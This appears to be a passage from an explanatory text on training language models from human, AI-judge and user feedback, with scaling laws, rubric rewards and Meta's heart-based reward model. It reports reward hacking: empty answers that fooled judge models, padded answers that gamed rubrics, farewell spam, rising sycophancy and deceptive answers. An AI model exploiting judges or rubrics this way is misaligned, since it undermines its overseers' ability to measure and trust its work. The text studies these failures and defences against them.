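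Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Its curve has the slope α − β log d − β and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). (The formula fails very close to the starting point, where the slope becomes infinite.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and halving β doubles both the highest reward and the distance at which it occurs. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

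In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty, the usual guard against over-optimisation, acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Collecting new verdicts during training should help more. Suppose developers split the same total distance into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total is

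k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the stages add βd log k to the final reward. This is a reason to keep raters working throughout a project, though Gao and colleagues derived the result without testing it, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages.

Two later papers support and extend these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality using GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for answer length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

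Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely push a model given the amount of preference data they have. They conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the possible gain by about 1.4.

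Aouad and colleagues ran experiments across that range of data, using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the verdicts. The formula fitted well, even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the broader finding that each further gain takes far more data than the last. They also tested the formula by selecting and reweighting stored answers, without training a language model by reinforcement learning.

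None of these three papers used paid raters to measure the true reward. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup cannot capture the gap between raters' judgements and what people want. If raters supplied the true reward, it could keep rising as answers became more persuasive without becoming more correct.

### Comparing versions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the finished system with adversarial prompts, safety tests and human judgements kept out of training. Raters provide these judgements in the outer loop. A developer gives two versions of the system the same prompts, shows raters the answers side by side, and counts how often they prefer each version.

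OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its predecessor of the same size, 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions, which is the fairer comparison. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the preferences particular to the raters who trained it.

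A win rate shows how often raters preferred one model's answers to another's, but not whether the answers were correct, so OpenAI's raters also recorded specific faults. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, they found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

New raters do not help if they miss the same mistakes as the old ones. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a company that chose versions by human approval would have picked the one whose mistakes were harder to spot. Developers who read a few examples themselves could be fooled in the same way. Each problem's full set of tests, about 34 on average, was more reliable than another ten-minute inspection would have been.

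Expert testers can look for problems that a fixed set of prompts misses. They can hold long conversations, follow up on something odd and notice a change in tone that no rating form covers. Their findings are harder to weigh, because developers must set a few people's unease against win rates from thousands of comparisons. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

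## Ratings given by other models

A judge model can rate answers much faster than people can. A program gives it the user's prompt, one or two answers and usually a rubric. The judge then returns a verdict, which can be a score, a yes or no for each criterion, or a choice between the answers. Developers can use this verdict directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, or collect many verdicts and train a reward model on them, as they do with raters' comparisons. The judge doesn't have to see everything the model wrote. OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that during reinforcement learning its graders do not see the chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer.

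### From a constitution to rubrics

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replaced raters' judgements about harm with a model's. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. They had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers in light of a principle and rewrite them, then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a judge model picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle.

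The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning. They kept the probability the judge gave each choice, so the reward model could learn that some pairs were close. Human raters still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The general method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces the use of written criteria as rewards back to Constitutional AI, which applied one fixed set of principles to every task. Many developers now use a separate rubric for each prompt.

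### One rubric, two answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward for an answer as

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. With only one criterion, checked by a program against a known answer, this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

The table applies the formula to the earlier question about red wine on a wool rug. The criteria are invented, but the weights are those Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria.

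| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against bleach | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Says to blot the stain, not rub it | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests testing a hidden patch first | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

Training would make answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely. With equal weights, both answers would score 0.67, so training would not favor the one that avoids damaging the rug.

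Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, though a single rating makes it harder to see why an answer scored badly.

The main experiments used OpenAI models to write rubrics, based on reference answers, for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then served as the judge in training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, so one pass through the 20,000 medical prompts produced 320,000 answers to grade.

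In relative terms, the best rubric method beat training on the judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% may come from answers that suited this judge. The GPQA-Diamond result is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key.

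Another comparison helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Training with plain ratings as the reward gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% for human-written rubrics. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. The paper describes even this as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

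### What people still decide

People still make many of the judgements in this process. They may write the rubric, or the reference answers from which a model writes it, and they decide how much each criterion counts. The judge model has usually been post-trained itself, so its ratings also reflect the preferences of the raters who helped train it. A company that replaces its raters with a judge model may therefore still be using raters' opinions, collected for an earlier project with different instructions.

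OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grading model with web access that looked for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. People independently checked the claims the grader extracted and agreed with it about their accuracy 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is plausible because the grader could search the web for every claim, but OpenAI did not report how often the grader and the people were each right.

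### Judge rewards in GPT-5 and Grok

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025. The company scored each response, in conversations representative of real use, for its level of sycophancy. The system card does not state whether a model assigned these scores, but a reinforcement-learning run produces so many responses that some kind of automated scoring is very likely.

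On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, and gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded it, scored 0.052. A slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These live tests suggest that the drop was not limited to the fixed set of messages. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the reward.

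According to its announcement *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI used advanced reasoning models as reward models to train its chatbot's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, which a simple program can't check. In blind comparisons on live traffic, Grok 4.1 beat the previous version 64.78% of the time.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that the scores for sycophancy and honesty got worse. The sycophancy test asks a question and adds a wrong suggestion from the user, such as that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen, when it is hydrogen. The honesty test, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure to lie contradicts what it says elsewhere. The table also includes results from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Lower numbers are better.

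| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.1, direct | Grok 4.20, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user's wrong suggestion | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Changes its answer to suit the user's beliefs | 0.36 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.35 |

The Grok 4.1 card says that training the model to be less sycophantic worked, but does not explain why its sycophancy rate nearly tripled. The Decoder's news report *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence made the model more sycophantic. This is possible, but xAI trained Grok 4.1 with human feedback and verifiable rewards as well as judge models, and the published figures don't show which was responsible.

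For Grok 4.20, in April 2026, xAI had a judge model rate the severity of undesirable behaviour, then reduced the reward accordingly. Sycophancy fell below Grok 4's level on the test with wrong suggestions, but barely changed on the other sycophancy test. That test adds opposite beliefs to the same conversation, such as that aliens are or aren't real, and checks whether the two responses differ substantially. A model can evidently learn to reject a wrong answer about chemistry while still adapting its opinions to the user. (The MASK test for Grok 4.20 was a modified version, and xAI thought the improvement might come from better instruction following.)

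xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists model-based grading among the methods used in safety training. It gives rates of 0.04% for sycophancy and 1.90% for dishonesty, but the tests had changed, so these are not comparable with the earlier figures.

### Familiar styles and empty answers

Judge models may favour answers that resemble their own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged its own answers than when people did, and Claude v1's was about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. Even a small preference would matter in training, because every update could push the model a little further towards the judge's style.

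Judges also make much cruder errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered one when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a correct reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match. The model in training learned to write only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept rewarding them.

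Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such empty answers, including a colon and a single blank space, on five sets of reasoning questions. The table shows how often several judges accepted them and how closely the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
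|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12.4% on average, but 57.7% when the answer to a problem from one mathematics set was a blank space. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not make the same mistake. The more lasting problem is that Qwen2.5-72B would have passed an ordinary audit. People checking its verdicts on normal answers would have found high agreement and missed its errors on abnormal ones, such as blanks. Reinforcement learning produces abnormal answers if they earn a reward.

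### Gaming the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for subtler versions of this problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific rubrics using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the judges' verdicts with a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. The real error rates may be higher, since a single vote from the panel was enough to count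 a criterion as met.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by mentioning only bleach when the rubric asked for a warning against bleach and ammonia. In the second, the judge credited something the answer did not state, perhaps treating a recommendation of wool detergent as a warning against bleach. In the third, the judge accepted a loose match, such as general advice about stains in place of the instruction to blot. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

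This casts some doubt on the HealthBench results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the final grader, but it does not show that the gains were unreal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the weak judge improved on HealthBench until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

A model can also exploit the rubric when the judge applies it correctly. Suppose a third answer about the rug meets all three criteria, then adds four paragraphs of padding and advises rinsing the wool with boiling water. It earns the full reward of 1.0 because no criterion covers padding or water temperature.

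Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, ratings for completeness rose by 1.07, while those for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

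The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not rerun the training with more negative criteria. They also trained only once in each setting, and the panel's verdicts came from models too.

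### Making judges harder to game

Developers can retrain a judge on the kind of answer that fools it. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained new judges on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller judge, Master-RM-7B, almost never accepted the empty answers, even though none of them had appeared among the fragments, and it still agreed closely with people. This is strong evidence that a known weakness can be fixed, but a model in training may learn to exploit a different one.

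Asking the same judge several times is less reliable. Repeated votes can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes the judge tends to make every time. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B reason before each verdict and took the majority of five votes, which reduced its average acceptance of empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9%. The same method raised the rate for a smaller model in the same family from 12.6% to 40.4%.

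A panel of different models is more promising, because a trick that works on one may fail on another, but it costs more. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation, so their experiment does not show how well a panel would resist such tricks if a model were trained against it.

Developers can avoid relying on a judge when answers can be checked. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that combined verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and found the combination better than either alone. Developers can also create tasks where they know what an honest answer would be. To train GPT-5's reasoning version, OpenAI disabled tools or removed information that a task required, then rewarded the model for admitting it could not finish. When asked about missing images, the model gave deceptive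 answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

Another approach is to change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit any one of them but cannot add a missing criterion, such as a warning about boiling water. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins.

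To compare such defences, researchers need to know which weakness a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built an environment where they give a judge known biases. They can then identify when the model starts to exploit a bias and test whether an AI agent can detect this from the training logs.

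### Judges in the outer loop

Companies also use judge models to compare finished versions, and can use them to screen user feedback before training on it. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, judge models checked answers for disallowed content and factual errors. For some factual tests, o3 listed the claims in each answer and looked them up online in groups of ten. By this measure, GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. If o3 tends to favour its own answers, that bias would have worked against GPT-5, which makes the result more convincing.

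Using the training judge for the final test is much riskier. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's true quality, q, plus an error, e. If training raises average quality by Δq and the average error by Δe, the judge reports an improvement of

Δq + Δe

If the quality of a model's answers changes by Δq and a judge's average error changes by Δe, the judge reports a change of Δq + Δe. As with reward models, new prompts do not remove the error, so the same judge will report roughly the same total again. A second judge, whose average error changes by Δf, reports Δq + Δf. The two reports differ by Δe − Δf, so comparing them reveals a problem only if the judges' errors have changed by different amounts. If both overrate long answers equally, they will report the same inflated result.

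In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the training judge's scores peaked at or very near the last checkpoint in every run. In runs trained with the weak judge, the panel's scores peaked around the middle of training, so a developer relying on the training judge would have released a version that the panel rated below an earlier one. Checking with a different judge would have revealed this, but a judge using the same rubric would still have missed whatever the rubric left out.

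The researchers also found a warning sign that requires no judge. They sampled answers from the model with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to write as if the rubric were there. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around the middle of training, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, though it measures how well a model has absorbed the rubric, not whether the rubric describes a good answer.

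## Thumbs and reactions as a reward

Han and colleagues at Meta trained the company's chatbot, Meta AI, partly on users' heart reactions, a method they called reinforcement learning from user feedback. Hearts come from the people who asked the questions, unlike the assessments of paid raters and judge models. The researchers argue that raters apply guidelines that researchers wrote, while the people who use a chatbot have their own goals, contexts and values. They treat a heart as a practical stand-in for users' true satisfaction and do not claim that their method optimises satisfaction itself.

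Some evidence suggests that users notice faults that judge models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 hard prompts, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing safety condition. They asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a comment about the error. The smaller model fixed 42.7% of the errors without the comment and 77.9% with it, and the larger one fixed 86.3% and 95.6%. The larger model had planted the errors and written the comments, but a second test used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. In that test, the smaller model's success rate rose from 26% to 53%, and the larger one's from 70% to 89%.

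In some of the real conversations, only the revision made with the user's complaint fixed the problem. In these cases, a judge model comparing the two revisions preferred the fixed one 54% of the time for the smaller model and 34% for the larger (it could also call a tie). These figures are unreliable because a model also decided which complaints had been resolved, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a person's. Users can also name the fault in a written complaint, which they can't do with a heart or a thumb. The study is therefore better evidence that users know something useful than that reaction buttons capture what they know.

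### Choosing the heart

Meta wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. To check that correlation, Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts each person sent that first day.

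A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 1.08 times the odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 1.05 times the odds for thumbs-up and 0.93 times for thumbs-down. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half of users stay, multiplying the odds by 1.08 raises that share to about 52%.) Thumbs-down predicted leaving almost as strongly as hearts predicted staying, since 1/0.93 is about 1.08. The researchers chose hearts partly because, in examples they read, hearts went with encouraging, positive replies, and they admit that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes".

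The link with retention is weaker support for training on hearts than it looks. People who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often, so getting more hearts from them might not make them stay. Ten percentage points is also a very large change when only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. Meta's most successful training run raised that share to about 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, that rise would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, assuming the regression measured hearts per message.

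### Learning from single verdicts

Han and colleagues built a training set of a million replies from live conversations and raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They used these examples to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to estimate the probability of a heart, which they call P[Love]. This is a user-signal model, a reward model that predicts one kind of user feedback.

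The model learned by minimising binary cross-entropy, a loss that judges one prediction at a time. If p is the predicted probability of a heart, the loss is

−log p if the user gave a heart, and −log(1 − p) if not

A predicted 10% chance of a heart gives a loss of 2.30 if the heart arrives and 0.11 if it doesn't. The pairwise loss for rater comparisons, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), uses two answers to the same prompt, so anything about the prompt that raises both scores equally cancels out. A heart applies to only one reply, so the prompt's effect doesn't cancel. Someone who has just written "thank you so much" might give a heart to almost any polite reply, and the user-signal model has to separate the reply's effect from the prompt's. A label of 0 is even harder to interpret, since a missing heart, like any missing rating, can mean almost anything.

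To test how much accuracy a model loses by learning from single answers instead of pairs, Meta's researchers took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic and randomly kept one answer from each pair. They labelled it 1 if raters had preferred it and 0 if they had rejected it. A model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples.

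But this was an easier task than learning from hearts. Because the researchers picked answers at random, every prompt was equally likely to come with a 1 or a 0, so learning which prompts attract approval didn't help a model. Real hearts cluster in recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations with the chatbot, so a model can predict many of them without judging the reply.

P[Love]'s own test has the same weakness. In conversations later than the training data, the model would score a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. But the two messages usually come from different conversations, so a model that only recognised affectionate conversations could do well. The researchers also found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and they expected it to be useful only for tone or style.

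### What a 50% score means

Adding extra hearts to the training data also inflates the predicted probabilities. In live conversations the odds of a heart are about 1 to 999. In the training set they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. A model that fits the training set well will therefore overstate the odds by the same factor, and the correction is

true odds = predicted odds / 111

A score of 50% means predicted odds of 1, so the true odds are 1/111 and the true chance of a heart is about 0.9%. A score of 10% corresponds to 0.1%, and a score of 90% to about 7.5%. (This assumes that Meta sampled at random within each group, those with hearts and those without.)

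The correction divides every answer's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change how answers rank. But it matters when developers add the probability to other rewards. Suppose the uncorrected probability of a heart is 50% for answer A and 10% for answer B, but B scores 0.2 points higher on helpfulness. With equal weights, A comes out ahead by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. After the correction, A's advantage in hearts is only about 0.008, so B comes out ahead by about 0.19.

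Choosing a larger weight for hearts doesn't fully solve this. Scores of 10% and 50% differ by 0.8 percentage points on the true scale, while scores of 50% and 90% differ by about 6.6 points, so no single weight can be right for both gaps. Developers can avoid the problem by using the logarithm of the odds as the reward, because the correction then subtracts about 4.7 from every score and leaves the gaps between answers unchanged.

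Advertising has a similar problem. According to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), online advertisers can bid and pay only for measurable responses such as clicks. A company that ranks ads by the bid times the predicted chance of a click needs those predictions to match actual click rates, or it may favour the wrong ad.

It is unclear how much the issue affected Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts and kept the best of four answers, a choice that depends on how the answers rank. But they also describe their method as linear mixing.

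### More hearts and more goodbyes

These experiments used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on raters' comparisons, so Meta used users' verdicts alongside raters' verdicts. Han and colleagues kept the weights on those two rewards fixed and varied only the weight on P[Love].

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
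|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live hearts | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is convincing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned whole users to versions, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

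Users were mostly responding to a change in the chatbot's personality. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Meta had checked beforehand that length had little effect on P[Love] scores, and average reply length changed by no more than 2%.

The researchers report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because only the differences between a pairwise reward model's scores matter. If the scores are on the reward model's original scale, an answer that scores 0.07 lower loses about 52% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.25 lower loses about 56%. By that measure, the drop was small at the lower weight and noticeable but not severe at the higher weight.

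Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. One likely reason is that users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped. The researchers kept the data largely unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to offset the problem, which seems to have worked only partly. However, tripling the heart weight did not make violations more common, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The paper's claim that helpfulness and safety were maintained is generous, particularly for the higher-weight version.

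The oddest change was that the version with the highest heart weight overused closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the chatbot replied with one farewell after another. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often give a heart when a conversation is ending well. P[Love] learned only that goodbyes and hearts occurred together, so reinforcement learning rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye.

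Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they were linked with people coming back, but training on them made the chatbot say goodbye more often. The researchers saw no repetitive farewells in the version that gave hearts less weight and considered it free of visible reward hacking, though its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. They suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, but left this for later work.

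### A tempting release gate

P[Love] looked even more useful for choosing between versions. Han and colleagues averaged its scores on 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and found a correlation of 0.95 between those averages and the changes in hearts measured in A/B tests. This check is quick and needs no live users, so a company can reject a version before any user sees it. The researchers advise using it only alongside measures of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, since on its own it would mostly favour a positive tone.

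Ten versions is a small sample. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99 for the correlation, but it assumes independent data points, and successive versions of one chatbot are not fully independent. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted changes are the right size, since a model that always predicted twice the real change would have a correlation of 1.

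The bigger problem is that Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts. Their warmth and style varied for other reasons, and users generally liked the versions that scored well. Training on P[Love] changes this relationship because it favours anything that raises the score, whether or not users care about it. For example, if P[Love] overrates goodbyes, training will produce more of them, and the score will rise faster than the number of hearts.

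The three-way experiment is a small test of this. Average P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Correcting the scores shrinks all small probabilities by nearly the same factor, so these percentages are roughly comparable. Both predicted increases were too high, as one would expect if training had exploited the model's mistakes. But they fall within the confidence intervals for the live results, so the difference could be chance.

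The version that kept saying goodbye did receive the most heart reactions, so it would have passed a test based on even a perfect forecast of hearts. Meta's character-chatbot team later found that models of user signals were unsafe to use directly as rewards.

### Training directly on thumbs

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labelled answers. Direct preference optimisation does this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, but two users rarely rate answers to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, introduced in *KTO* (2024), needs only single answers labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh the two differently.

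*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the method compactly. Let r be the logarithm of how much more probable an answer is under the current model than under a frozen copy, and let z₀ be the KL divergence between the two models, which serves as the reference point. Training maximises the average of

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for desirable answers, and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for undesirable ones

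Training therefore makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less so. Because σ flattens at both ends, the gradient shrinks for answers far from the reference point. With β = 1, it is about 14 times smaller at a distance of 4 than at the reference point. The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers compensate when one label is much rarer than the other.

This method suits thumbs better than hearts, because a thumbs-down is an explicit negative rating. Treating every message without a heart as undesirable would penalise 999 out of 1,000 answers, most of them ordinary. The method learns from stored answers, and *KTO* left adapting it to answers written during training for future work. The method also does not correct for which users chose to leave a thumb.

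### Who presses the buttons

People rate an answer when it delights them or, far more often, when something has gone wrong, according to Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. The two researchers, from the technology company Cisco, cite a live system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, while their corrected estimate was 83%. That example comes from their own earlier publication, and the 83% is an estimate too, but the arithmetic shows how such a gap can arise. If q is the true share of satisfactory answers and unhappy users are k times as likely to leave a rating, the share of ratings that are positive is

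q / (q + k(1 − q))

If 83% of users are satisfied (q = 0.83), unhappy users must be about 9.5 times as likely as satisfied ones to rate for 34% of ratings to be positive. The share would also be 34% if half of users were satisfied (q = 0.5) and unhappy users were 1.9 times as likely to rate (k = 1.9), so the ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether the system satisfies most people or only half of them.

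Morandi and Viswanathan ran into this problem when they tested their correction on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the true ratings. Their method sorts conversations by topic and estimates how often people leave ratings in each. Without outside information about response rates, the Bayesian corrections they tried missed the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points. With a rough estimate of those rates, their best method missed by 4 to 13 points, compared with 25 to 43 for the uncorrected average.

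One proposal is to infer the missing information from the feedback itself, including the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. But that ratio also depends on how good the answers are, so it can't cleanly separate quality from users' willingness to rate. Asking a random sample of users for a verdict would be more direct, provided most of them answered.

An A/B test is less vulnerable to this bias. If unhappy users are 9.5 times as likely to rate either version, the better version will still get the higher share of positive ratings, even though both shares are far too low. The comparison fails if a new version changes who responds, for instance if a warmer tone leads more of the satisfied users to leave a rating.

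Users can also like answers that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Claude in conversations with the potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their view of reality. Where this potential was moderate or severe, the share of thumbs-up was above the average for all rated conversations. It was also above average where a user's view of reality seemed to have become distorted. A user who hasn't yet discovered that a belief is false has no reason to press thumbs-down. The share was well below average where the user's value judgements or actions had been distorted, but those cases often included signs of regret.

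### What a press sends to the company

When a user rates one answer, the company usually receives much more than that answer. The table summarises the terms for consumer accounts, based on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, with its accompanying questions and answers.

| Company | What a rating can share | Storage | Use in training |
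|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire conversation | No period given for feedback | Allowed, even after the user opts out of training |
| Anthropic | The entire conversation, without raw content from connected services | Up to 5 years | Allowed, after the company removes the link to the user's ID |
| Google | The conversation and its files, plus the last 24 hours of chats if the user has turned Keep Activity off | Up to 3 years, disconnected from the account | Allowed, and trained reviewers may read it |

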